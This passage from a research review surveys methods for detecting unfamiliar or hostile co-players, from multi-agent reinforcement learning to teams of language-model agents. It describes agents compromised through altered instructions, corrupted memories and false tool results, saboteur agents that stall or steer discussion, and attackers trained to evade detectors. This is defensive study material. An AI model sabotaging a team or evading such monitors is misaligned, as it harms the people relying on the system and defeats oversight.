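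Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different designs. The fixed-distance condition may be reasonable for another company's cars, if the features distinguish them from familiar cars. It is much less reasonable for an adversarial co-player, which can deliberately stay close to familiar behaviour.

### When the agent's own actions shape the data

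Unlike an image classifier, an agent influences its next input. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied anomaly detection in this setting mostly without co-players. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three methods by changing the physics of simple simulations or corrupting the images an agent received, and found that ensembles worked best. By 2024, PEDM was the leading detector on such tests.

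*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argued that the tests were too easy. Many of them added fresh random noise at every step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors for a long time. Leading detectors also looked for errors in predicting the next step and judged each step separately, so they could miss a slight disturbance that lasted. Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with noise, then kept its strength the same and changed only how the noise at one step depended on earlier noise. PEDM's AUC averaged between 0.51 and 0.59 in three groups of tests, not much better than chance.

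Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. It then measures how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from those in training. In the simplest test, its AUC was 0.89 or 0.83, depending on the kind of dependence. Combined with CUSUM, it raised the alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while the equivalent version of PEDM never did. PEDM was still better at detecting severe faults in older tests, with an AUC of 0.98 against DEXTER's 0.55 in one case. Detecting unfamiliar co-players requires both abilities, because some differences show in a single step and others only in the order of actions.

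*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares most of the methods in this section under the same conditions. An agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and a fault begins a third of the way through the episode. The nine kinds of fault include noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics, and the table shows averages over all nine. If a detector raised no alarm, its delay counts as 334 steps, the time left in the episode.

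| Detector | AUC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Divergence from similar past trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM had the best AUC but the longest delay, because its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs, and scores after a fault usually rose above normal but rarely reached that level. No detector was best for every fault. Statistics of recent steps were almost perfect at detecting three sensor faults, while PEDM did best when the physics changed.

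The fault most like an unfamiliar co-player altered the spacecraft's motion only when the agent fired the main engine, much as a partner might behave normally until our agent takes a certain action. This fault was the hardest to detect. The best AUC was 0.636, and the detector that achieved it never raised an alarm before the episode ended. Larger changes were easier to detect. For a fault that scaled all of the spacecraft's movements, PEDM's AUC rose from 0.61 at the mildest setting to 0.93 at the most severe. These results come from one simulation and one trained agent, so the ranking could change elsewhere.

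Mittag and colleagues also found that scores can drift during a normal episode. Even with no fault, the trajectory-divergence detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUC of 0.81. Its average AUC for real faults was 0.90, but this fell to 0.54 when they compared each score with one from the same moment in a normal run. Encounters with co-players also have phases. Cars approach one another, slow down and negotiate, so a detector should compare the tenth second of a new encounter with the tenth second of familiar ones.

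A detector's calibration can go out of date because the agent acts on the detector's output. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study an agent that predicts where others will move and uses conformal methods to decide how much distance to keep. When it keeps more distance, the others move differently, and the prediction errors that developers collected earlier no longer apply. Binny and Dixit therefore collect new data with the more careful agent, recalculate the distance, and repeat until it settles. They prove that the distance settles if each change in it leads to a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two or three agents, this improved the success rate by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. The same problem would arise for an agent that becomes cautious whenever it suspects a stranger, since familiar partners may respond to its caution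 in ways that look unfamiliar.

Finally, a new environment can look like a new co-player. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish faults that change only what the agent observes from those that change how the environment responds. For our agent, a stranger and a wet road both belong to the second group. In the rain, familiar drivers brake earlier, so prediction errors rise and the detector wrongly flags those drivers as strangers. The agent could check whether its errors have risen for all the nearby cars at once, or whether its own braking distance has changed. Either would suggest that the road is the cause, but the first check isn't available in a game with a single opponent. Developers could also calibrate the detector on familiar drivers in all weather. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also widen the range of scores that count as normal, so the detector would miss more strangers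 on dry days.

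## How well do detectors work in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Most experiments on detecting abnormal co-players start with a team that has trained together. Researchers then take control of one member, or corrupt what it observes, and check whether the others notice. In these tests, agents can often recognise a compromised teammate within a few steps. But they have learned from thousands of games how that teammate normally plays, an advantage they wouldn't have with a stranger.

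### Predicting a teammate's next action

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a detector that each agent runs using only its own observations:

1. Developers train the team and then freeze its policies.
2. The team plays another 20,000 games. For each teammate, the agent trains a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the teammate's next action.
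3. After deployment, the agent scores each action the teammate takes. The score is ln(p/p*), where p is the probability the network gave to that action and p* is the probability it gave to the most likely action.
4. The agent averages the scores over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the network predicts that a teammate will attack with probability 0.6, retreat with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.1. Attacking then scores 0, retreating −0.69 and waiting −1.79. A teammate that behaves as predicted averages −0.39. If the teammate instead attacks once, retreats once and waits twice while the predictions stay the same, its average is −1.07, which triggers an alarm if the threshold is −1.

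Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test uses the same ratio without the logarithm. The logarithm gives very unlikely actions more weight. An action with a predicted probability of 0.001 would score −6.4 in this example, enough to pull a six-step average below the threshold even if the teammate took the most likely action at the other five steps. Dividing by p* keeps vague predictions from counting against the teammate. If the network assigns five actions the same probability and none a higher one, each of the five scores 0. Like any detector that flags only improbable behaviour, this one misses co-players that are too predictable, because a teammate that always takes the most likely action gets the highest possible average.

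Kazari and his co-authors tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a chase with three hunters and one prey, and a foraging game with five agents. When an attacker chose one teammate's actions to minimise the team's reward, the detector's AUC was between 0.979 and 1. When the attacker only corrupted the teammate's observations, the AUC was between 0.873 and 0.999, and was lowest in the foraging game. The other agents can't see the corrupted observations, only how the teammate acts on them.

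These figures count each game once, so the false alarm rate already allows for the agents checking at every step. In the StarCraft battle with ten agents, where a game can last 150 steps, the agents recognised both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took a larger share of the game in the chase, which lasts 25 steps. Each hunter has only five actions, and all five are about equally likely at the start, so even a compromised hunter's first moves score close to 0. StarCraft agents have more than ten actions, some of which a normal teammate is very unlikely to take.

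The window length also affects how quickly a detector works. An average over a few steps fluctuates a lot, so developers have to set a lower threshold to keep false alarms rare, which slows detection. A long window slows detection when an attack begins partway through a game, because the teammate's earlier normal behaviour keeps the average high.

### Attackers that know about the detector

Kazari and colleagues also used knowledge of how the detector worked to train attackers to harm the team without triggering it. In most of the games, an attacker could avoid detection only by acting much like the original teammate, which reduced the harm it did. But in the foraging game, one attacker did as much damage as an attacker that wasn't trained to avoid detection, and the team detected it in only about 20% of games.

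Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another's actions well, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy ruins the result. The total variation limit on detection depends only on how much a teammate's behaviour changes, so a small change can escape any detector even if it does great harm.

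They also prove that solving a simplified version of the attacker's problem gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do while keeping its average score above the threshold. They search for that solution with reinforcement learning, so the estimated limit will be too low if the search misses the best attack.

### Teammates with continuous actions

Many robots choose continuous quantities, such as how much force to apply to each joint, so an agent can't list every action with its probability. In Kazari, Shereen and Dán's *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network instead predicts an average action and a covariance matrix, which together define a bell curve with one dimension for each quantity in the action. To compute the score, the detector again divides the probability density at the chosen action by the highest density,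 then takes the logarithm. For a bell curve, this equals minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the chosen action and the average one.

If the prediction is right, the squared distance has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. The score therefore has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, however much the predictions vary between situations. The agent can then use CUSUM to detect a shift in the mean, keeping one running total for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high.

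In one test, two-legged robots carry a package together. Each robot controls four joints, so a normal teammate's scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose a teammate's actions are always at a squared distance of 10 from the average action, for a score of −5. Each score is 2.12 standard deviations below the mean. After subtracting an allowance of 0.5, the agent adds 1.62 to the first total at every step, so the total passes a threshold of 5 at the fourth step. A teammate that always takes the average action scores 0, which is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. This adds 0.91 to the second total at every step and triggers an alarm at the sixth. The new version can therefore detect an overly predictable teammate that the 2023 detector would miss.

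The method relies on the bell curve fitting well. In four games, normal teammates' average scores were close to the theoretical values, for example −2.010 against a theoretical −2. A single bell curve would work badly if a teammate sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because running straight into the obstacle would then look normal.

When the attacker tried only to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was at least 0.993 in all four games. The average detection time for this attack was typically under five steps, excluding games in which the agents raised no alarm. The table shows results for two cruder kinds of interference, random actions and small harmful changes to the teammate's normal actions. "Damage" is the reward the team lost, as a share of what it lost to the most damaging attack.

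| Game | Random actions: AUC | Random actions: damage | Small changes: AUC | Small changes: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots carrying a package | 0.995 | 66% | 0.674 | 32% |
| Hunters chasing prey | 0.843 | 91% | 0.653 | 31% |
| Chase with hiding places | 0.677 | 66% | 0.884 | 27% |
| Pistons moving a ball | 0.997 | 18% | 0.581 | 9% |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very little impact can escape the detector, but the table only partly supports this. In the chase with hiding places, random actions did two thirds as much damage as the worst attack, yet the detector often failed to distinguish them from normal play. In the piston game, random actions did little damage and the detector caught almost all of them.

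Much of the detector's evidence comes from correlations between the parts of an action. When the researchers used a simpler bell curve that left out these correlations, the AUC for random actions in the game with three hunters fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Normal hunters combine their movements in consistent ways, much as familiar drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds, but random actions do not follow these patterns.

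An agent could also ignore its teammates' actions and look for anything odd in its own observations. Kazari and colleagues tried this in two of the games, using an existing method based on Mahalanobis distance. For the most damaging attack, the AUC was 0.61 in one game and 0.55 in the other. For random actions it was 0.5, no better than chance.

### Why strangers are a harder case

Both detectors test whether a particular teammate is still following the policy it had in training. An agent that meets a stranger has no network trained on that stranger's games. It could run the stranger's actions through the networks for all its known teammates and raise an alarm if every score was abnormal. But a harmless car from another company might well set off that alarm, and so might a familiar teammate after a software update.

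The two studies don't measure how often this would happen. Their normal games included only policies the networks had learned to predict, and their abnormal games included only attacks or random actions. A high AUC shows the detector can separate these two groups, but its scores for competent but unfamiliar co-players might fall anywhere between them.

The false alarm rates also come from games without an attack. During an attack, teammates that aren't attacked themselves may face situations they never met in training and behave unusually. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, show how this can mislead a detector. Their method raises an alarm when small changes in an agent's observations would have an unusually large effect on its policy. In one game with five agents, they interfered with agent 3 from step 5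 to step 8, but the first alarm, at step 7, was for agent 1.

In six combinations of game and training method, the first alarm was for the agent that caused the trouble in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases. Shefin and colleagues then trace the problem back, using a network from training that estimates how each agent's actions affect the others' results. This raised the accuracy to between 88.2% and 99.4%, and corrected 40% to 71% of the cases where the first alarm was for the wrong agent. The tracing step assumes that the trouble starts with a single agent, and it requires information about the whole team that a car meeting strangers on the road wouldn't have.

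### When an opponent's behaviour confuses the agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied competitive games between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. They started with agents that had learned to play well through self-play, which they call victims. They then trained adversaries against each victim, with the victim's policy held fixed, using less than 3% as many time steps as the victim's own training. In the running game, the adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet it beat the victim in 86% of games, whereas a normal blocker won 47%.

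To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim by always showing it the opponent in a typical starting position. The blinded victim won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had evidently been winning because of how the victim reacted to its posture, not because it physically blocked the way. Against the normal blocker, blinding raised the victim's loss rate from 47% to 78%.

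A victim that had to use one setting for every game would do better blinded only if more than about 27% of its opponents were adversaries of this kind. A victim that quickly recognised the adversary might do well against both kinds of opponent by ignoring only the adversary's position. Gleave and colleagues didn't test such a switch, but they examined whether the victim's own neural network contained the evidence needed to trigger it.

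They recorded the activations in the victim's network over 20,000 steps against one normal opponent and fitted a density model to them. They then used the model to measure how likely the activations produced by other opponents were. The adversary produced the least likely activations, and an opponent that moved at random produced only slightly more likely ones. Activations produced by other normal opponents were generally almost as likely as those produced by the opponent used to fit the model. In sumo between humanoid robots, however, they were as unlikely as those produced by the random opponent.

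A detector based on this model might therefore raise an alarm for every new sumo wrestler. It could also flag opponents that pose little threat, because how strange an opponent looked was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and the running game, although random ones looked almost as strange as the adversary. In the penalty shootout, both won between 30% and 50% of games, perhaps partly because a kicker can miss the goal unaided. In sumo between humanoids, the adversary beat two of the three victims less often than the best normal opponent did.

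Gleave and colleagues used the density model to explain the victim's defeats, and didn't set an alarm threshold or report how soon a victim could have noticed the adversary. One practical advantage of their approach is that an agent always has access to its own network. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead measures how far the suspected agent's activations are from their average in normal runs, which is impossible if that agent runs another company's private software.

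Later adversaries may also be harder to spot. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) points out that the original ones behave so oddly that they can be recognised even in still images, and describes less conspicuous attackers that control the opponent only partially. Retraining the victim doesn't solve the problem. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim in the running game, the original adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. As in the Go studies, a new adversary could then beat the retrained victim. It tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first adversary had.

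### Comparing agents with one another

An agent that has no record of how its co-players normally behave can look for one that behaves differently from the rest. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this for simulated traffic lights that learn to coordinate by exchanging messages. The detector summarises how each light moves between traffic situations and actions, and how it communicates with its neighbours. It then measures how easily random splits of the data separate each light from the others.

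Murimi tested grids of 25 and 100 lights, with 10%, 20% or 30% of them compromised in one of four ways. The best result was an AUC of 0.982 in the larger grid, when 10% of the lights were stuck on one phase or coordinating to hold the same phase. The average across all conditions was only 0.727 in the larger grid and 0.581 in the smaller one. Used alone, the communication statistics did worse than chance in the larger grid, with an average AUC of 0.340, so they tended to rank compromised lights as more normal than uncompromised ones. A light that always does the same thing can look more certain, and so more trustworthy, than one that responds to traffic.

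In these tests, the detector was also given the share of lights that had been tampered with, and it flagged exactly that share. Even in the two best cases, nearly a quarter of the lights it flagged had not been tampered with. Cutting off communication with flagged lights didn't reliably help, and in one condition it made the results significantly worse.

Looking for the odd one out also means that an agent counts as abnormal only if it differs from the agents around it. A harmless but unfamiliar agent would stand out in a uniform fleet, while unfamiliar agents would go unnoticed if the whole fleet were made up of similar ones. The method is therefore better suited to a large system in which most agents are known to be sound than to a meeting between two cars.

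### New agents and new rules

Detectors can also flag teams larger than those seen in training. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, use PISA, an autoencoder that compresses the observations of any number of agents into a list of fixed length. They trained it on groups of one, two and three agents, and set an alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in training. The error exceeded the threshold for groups of four and five agents, and for a pair of cooks in a kitchen game when one of them received random noise instead of its normal observations.

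The first result doesn't show that the method can recognise an unfamiliar policy, because the novelty was the number of agents, which a program could count. Jayalath and colleagues suggest that the method could also detect adversarial agents, but they didn't test it on any, and they report no false alarm rate. They also averaged the errors over many games, so the results don't show how quickly an agent could raise an alarm during a game. The method correctly detected that the group sizes were new, but the communication system still worked. After learning policies for those sizes, teams of four and five did much better with the compressed observations than without communication.

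*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that plays a version of Monopoly designed for testing how agents cope with change, in which the rules can change during a tournament. The agent stores the rules as logical statements, predicts the result of each move, and compares its prediction with what happens. Suppose a player with 500 dollars pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally 50 dollars. The agent predicts that the player will have 450 dollars left. If the player has 477, the agent searches for a fine that would explain the difference, finds that it must now be 23 dollars, and updates its rules.

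A separate team ran the evaluation and kept the changes secret from the agent's developers. It tried more than 60 changes to the actions available, the ways players can interact, and the relations between properties. The agent detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty, with no false alarms. In the remaining combination, difficult changes to relations, it detected 80%. It missed some of these because it never took the action that would have revealed them. For example, a new rule for the green properties had no visible effect unless the agent acquired the whole set. In the developers' own tests, updating the rules also raised the agent's win rate from 76% to 83% after changes to actions, and by more after the other two kinds of change.

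Such a clean record would be much harder to achieve with co-players. A single violation can prove that a rule has changed, because a rule gives a definite prediction, but a co-player's policy usually gives only probabilities. Thai and colleagues say that their agent doesn't model its opponents' strategies. It could detect an opponent taking an action that the rules don't include, such as offering a loan, but not an opponent suddenly refusing every trade, because that breaks no rule.

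### How the studies compare

| Study | What was new | What the detector saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazari and colleagues, 2023 | A known teammate's policy, after an attack | The teammate's actions | AUC of 0.873 to 1 for attackers that didn't try to hide |
| Kazari and colleagues, 2025 | A known teammate's policy, with continuous actions | The teammate's actions | AUC of at least 0.993 for the most damaging attack, but as low as 0.581 for small changes |
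| Shefin and colleagues | One teammate's actions, after an attack | How sensitive each agent's policy was to its observations | Correct source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases after tracing |
| Gleave and colleagues | Adversarial, random and normal opponents | The victim's own activations | Adversaries looked least likely, but normal opponents sometimes looked as odd as random ones |
| Murimi | Compromised traffic lights | Every light's behaviour and communication | Average AUC of 0.581 with 25 lights and 0.727 with 100 |
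| Jayalath and colleagues | Extra agents, or noise in place of observations | All the agents' observations | Errors above the threshold, with no false alarm rate |
| Thai and colleagues | Rules and available actions | The state of the game | 80% to 100% detected, with no false alarms |

The highest detection figures come from studies in which the detector had an accurate model of one teammate or of the rules. Only Gleave and colleagues included competent opponents that were new to the detector and not designed to exploit the agent. In sumo, their model couldn't distinguish those opponents from random ones. A better test for our agent would include familiar co-players, harmless strangers and harmful strangers, and report how often the detector flagged each group.

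## Can language-model agents tell when they face an unfamiliar or hostile agent?

Language-model agents have two advantages over the simulated robots and game-playing agents in most of the experiments so far. They talk to their co-players, and a few sentences can reveal more about a co-player than a few moves. Their training data also contains much text by other language models, so they may recognise a co-player they have never worked with. But recognising the model doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent built on a well-known model can turn hostile if someone slips it harmful instructions. Researchers have mostly studied how to identify the model behind an agent separately from how to find the hostile members of a team.

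### Recognising a model from its answers

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested interlocutor awareness, their term for the ability to infer who one is talking to. They used nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. One model, the target, answered a question, and another, the identifier, read the answer and picked the target's family from a list that included "Cannot Identify". The questions came from six datasets covering maths, programming, news summaries, conversation, politics and moral dilemmas.

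Identifiers were best at recognising their own model family, and many named it correctly more than 90% of the time. They were much worse at recognising other families, though most had some success with GPT, perhaps because other models' training data contains so much GPT text.

The own-family result is weaker than it looks. On maths, the GPT models had an F1 score of only 0.37 for recognising GPT. F1 is twice the product of precision (the share of "GPT" verdicts that are right) and the detection rate (the share of GPT answers that get this verdict), divided by their sum. An identifier that always answered "GPT" would score 0.36, because it would detect every GPT answer but have a precision of only 22%, as two of the nine targets were GPT models. In a further check, the GPT models scored 0.34 for their own family and at most 0.02 for any other, which suggests that they labelled nearly every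 answer "GPT". The Claude models did somewhat better, scoring about 0.4 for both Claude and GPT, compared with 0.31 for guessing at random between the two.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) describes a similar bias. When models had to identify which model wrote a text, they mostly answered GPT or Claude, and their written reasoning often linked those two families with advanced models and high-quality writing. The study concludes that current models can't reliably recognise their own text.

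Accuracy also varied with the target's release date. Identifiers were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their training data ended, but only 14.9% of the time about later ones. Random guessing among the five families would be right about 20% of the time. Exposure in training probably explains part of the gap, but the two groups also contained different models. By the dates Choi and colleagues list, at most four of the nine targets came out before any identifier's cutoff. One of those was GPT-4o-mini, from the family that other models recognise best.

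Models can also fail to recognise a co-player that is old enough to appear in their training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly attributed code by Llama 3.1 only 3% of the time, even though Llama 3.1 came out before Claude's training cutoff. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can look up a co-player online. But new co-players also keep appearing, and an agent is most likely to need help with those.

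This was a closed-set test, because every target belonged to one of the five listed families. "Cannot Identify" was therefore never the right answer, and choosing it indicated uncertainty about which of the five was correct. To test whether a model would recognise that a target belongs to none of the listed families, researchers would have to include targets from a sixth family.

### Rejecting models that aren't on the list

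Several studies from 2026 include unlisted models, but they use a separate program rather than a language model for identification. An agent could use such a program as a tool.

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes how an online service could identify the model behind a visiting agent by asking multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. For example, when asked to choose a shape for a board-game token, Gemini 3.7 Flash picked a cone in 19 of 20 trials, while Kimi K2.6 picked a car every time. The service compares the agent's answers with how often each known model chose each option, much as a type-based agent compares a co-player's actions with the probabilities its types gave them. With ten questions, this method identified the right model out of 25 candidates 99.0% of the time.

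In the open-set test, which used 30 questions, some of the 25 models were removed from the program's records, and the program could reject an agent that matched none of the rest. The threshold was set so that the program would reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of known models.

| Known models | Unknown models | Unknown models rejected, 1% target | Unknown models rejected, 5% target | Unknown models rejected, 10% target |
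|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 15 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 10 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

The detection rate falls as the list of known models grows, presumably because an unknown model is more likely to resemble one of them. The false alarm rate stays near its target. With 20 known models and a 5% target, the program identified 94.7% of known models correctly. But if one in 20 visiting agents ran an unknown model, about half of the program's rejections would be false alarms.

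Yan and colleagues estimate that answering 10 to 30 of these questions adds at most about 14 cents to the agent's costs. A surprising answer also does no harm. But the questions measure preferences that may have nothing to do with the task. A liking for cones, for example, is little evidence of whether an agent will keep a promise. And a model that isn't on the list could negotiate exactly like one that is.

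LIDAR, a method from Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), uses behaviour closer to the agent's work. It gives a coding agent three small tasks, each in two versions. The tasks show whether the agent checks its changes without being told to, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. LIDAR turns the records of these runs into 272 numbers in total and compares them with earlier runs using Mahalanobis distance.

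LIDAR's developers registered 16 models and tested the method on four unregistered ones from the same families. LIDAR wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of runs by unregistered models, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. It accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of runs by registered models, and rejected or misnamed the rest. LLMmap, an older method that identifies models from their answers to set questions, wrongly accepted 90% to 100% of the unregistered runs. The comparison favoured LIDAR, because its rejection step had been trained with four other unregistered models, while LLMmap's version had no such examples.

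Developers can also train a detector to reject unfamiliar models by treating some known models as unknown. The method in *DistDNA* (2026) removes one, two or four known models from its list during training, keeps each removed model's closest rival on the list, and learns to reject the removed ones. When tested on models absent from its training, it produced more than twice as many correct, accepted identifications as LLMmap's detector. Developers could use the same approach for co-players of any kind by training a detector without one type and checking whether it flags that type as unfamiliar. This assumes that new co-players will differ from the known types in roughly the way that the known types differ from one another.

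### Recognising copies and people

A copy of the agent itself is a special kind of familiar co-player. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) sets up a conversation in which one model questions another and then decides whether they are the same model. The other may be a different model instructed to imitate the questioner. This is open-set recognition with a single known class, because the questioner answers only yes or no and can reject a stranger without naming it.

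Copies of an agent have a reason to recognise each other in games, since two agents that reason alike may be able to count on each other's cooperation. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition in a repeated public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma after receiving a score for how similar their co-player was to them. The models typically defected, but they began to cooperate as the score rose.

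The researchers supplied that score, so the result concerns how agents use information about similarity, not whether they can detect similarity themselves. If agents do cooperate more with apparent copies of themselves, others have a reason to pose as copies. A real copy can still be a poor partner, as with the two copies of one model that read the same maze coordinates in opposite orders.

Telling people from machines also matters, because an agent may need to model them differently. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged whether the responses in spoken dialogues came from a person or a machine. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for human judges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labelled almost every response human, and at least one had the opposite bias. All nine are older than today's leading models.

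*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides a similar test for text, using 557 pairs of conversations from an earlier experiment with people. In each pair, one conversation is with a human and the other is with an AI, ranging from the 1966 chatbot ELIZA to GPT-4.5, and the judge must identify the human. Seeing both conversations side by side makes this easier than our agent's usual task. Our agent usually faces a single co-player, and the two possible answers may not be equally likely.

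### Finding a hostile member of a team

Researchers usually study hostile agents in teams of language-model agents that solve problems together by exchanging messages. An attacker gains control of one or more members by changing their instructions, stored memories or tool results. The compromised agents generally run the same model as the honest ones, so identifying the model wouldn't expose them.

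BlindGuard looks for agents whose messages don't fit in. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, designed it to learn without any examples of attacks:

1. A language model turns each agent's message into an embedding.
2. The detector combines this with the average embedding of the agents that communicate with it directly, and the average for the whole team.
3. During training, the detector sees only normal conversations. The developers add random noise to some of the embeddings and train a network to place normal agents close together and the noisy ones far away.
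4. In use, each agent's anomaly score depends on how little it resembles the rest of the team, on average.

All the real attacks were therefore new to BlindGuard. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and on which agents could communicate with each other. G-Safeguard, an older detector that learns from labelled attacks, scored between 0.94 and 1 on the kinds of attack it had trained on. But when it was trained only on altered instructions and tested on corrupted memories, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.79. Labelled examples helped G-Safeguard a lot with known attacks, but what it learned from them doesn't seem to have transferred well to other kinds.

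An operator can't use these figures to decide when to raise an alarm, because Miao and colleagues always included exactly three compromised agents and BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a team with no compromised agents, it would flag three honest ones. Like Murimi's detector for traffic lights, BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, so it could miss a saboteur that writes like the others.

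Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied agents that stay polite and keep to their assigned roles while doing harm by steering the discussion or slowing it down. In teams without a leader, accuracy on programming problems fell from 84% to 51% when one saboteur gradually shifted the group towards a different problem. When the saboteur dragged out the discussion instead, accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed, but the team used 68% more text to reach its answers.

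Their detector, AgentXposed, uses only information available to an outside user, such as the agents' roles, messages, tool use and answers to follow-up questions. A language model rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and humility, and updates the ratings during the discussion. If an agent's ratings move by more than one point on average, the detector questions it further, adapting each question to the previous answers. The final verdict depends on how far the ratings have moved. The researchers don't describe any training on labelled attacks.

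The detector's F1 scores for the hidden attacks ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. In teams with a central coordinator, its scores were above 0.89 for two cruder attacks, in which the agent stated false facts or was told to adopt a malicious personality. Stalling was the hardest attack to spot. In teams without a leader, the detector caught 56% of the stalling agents, and about a quarter of the agents it flagged in that test were honest.

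A better questionnaire might not help much in detecting stalling, because a saboteur that keeps raising unnecessary concerns can write the same messages as an honest agent that worries too much. Relying on changes in the ratings is also weak because a hostile or merely unfamiliar agent that behaves the same way throughout may show little change.

### Looking inside the agent

AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, examines the activations inside each agent's language model instead of its messages. After the agent writes a response, the detector compares the direction of the last layer's activations at the final token (the last word or part of a word) with the average direction in harmless runs. The anomaly score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The default threshold of 0.12 corresponds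 to an angle of about 28 degrees.

The test attacks used altered instructions, false tool results and corrupted memories. Average F1 was 0.94 when the agents worked in synchronised rounds and 0.93 when each acted as soon as it had something to do. The false alarm rate was 4% to 7%. About 50 harmless runs were enough to calculate a good average. The same study retested BlindGuard, which had an average F1 of 0.56 in synchronised teams and 0.31 to 0.35 in the others. That comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but the gap is large.

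It is less clear how well AcMAS would do on a new kind of attack. The average comes only from harmless runs, but the developers chose the threshold using labelled attacks of the same kinds as those in the test, so they never tested it on a kind they had left out. The best thresholds for the five sets of attacks all lay between 0.10 and 0.14, and F1 stayed above 0.92 in that range, which suggests that the threshold would carry over fairly well. However, performance dropped when the agents moved to a new subject area, until the developers added harmless runs from that area to the average.

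The detector may also have reacted to unusual instructions rather than hostility. In one of the memory tests, the compromised agents had a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's input) from the honest ones, telling them to convince the others of their answer. An honest agent with unusual instructions might also set off an alarm. In the unsynchronised teams, honest agents had different instructions for different roles and false alarms remained rare, so ordinary variation in instructions does not seem to be a problem. None of the three studies tested an agent that was unfamiliar but harmless.

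| Source | What the detector sees | What it learned from | Results on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Messages and who talks to whom | Normal conversations, some with added noise | AUC of 0.60 to 0.94, all attacks new |
| Xie and colleagues | Roles, messages, tool use and answers to questions | No labelled attacks described | F1 of 0.65 to 0.81 for hidden attacks |
| *When Agents Go Rogue* | Activations inside each agent | Harmless runs, with a threshold set on labelled attacks | Average F1 of 0.93 to 0.94, on the same kinds of attack |

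The most accurate of the three methods is also the hardest to use with unfamiliar agents, because an agent can't read the activations of another company's model. Even within one organisation, each kind of model needs its own average, and AcMAS's developers tested only teams in which every agent ran the same model. An agent could instead monitor its own activations while it reads a co-player's messages, as Gleave and colleagues did with the networks of their simulated robots. AcMAS's design gives this idea some support, because it assumes that a hostile message also shifts the activations of the agents that receive it. Its developers say that attackers who gradually adapt to the detector remain an open problem.

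### What a verified identity adds

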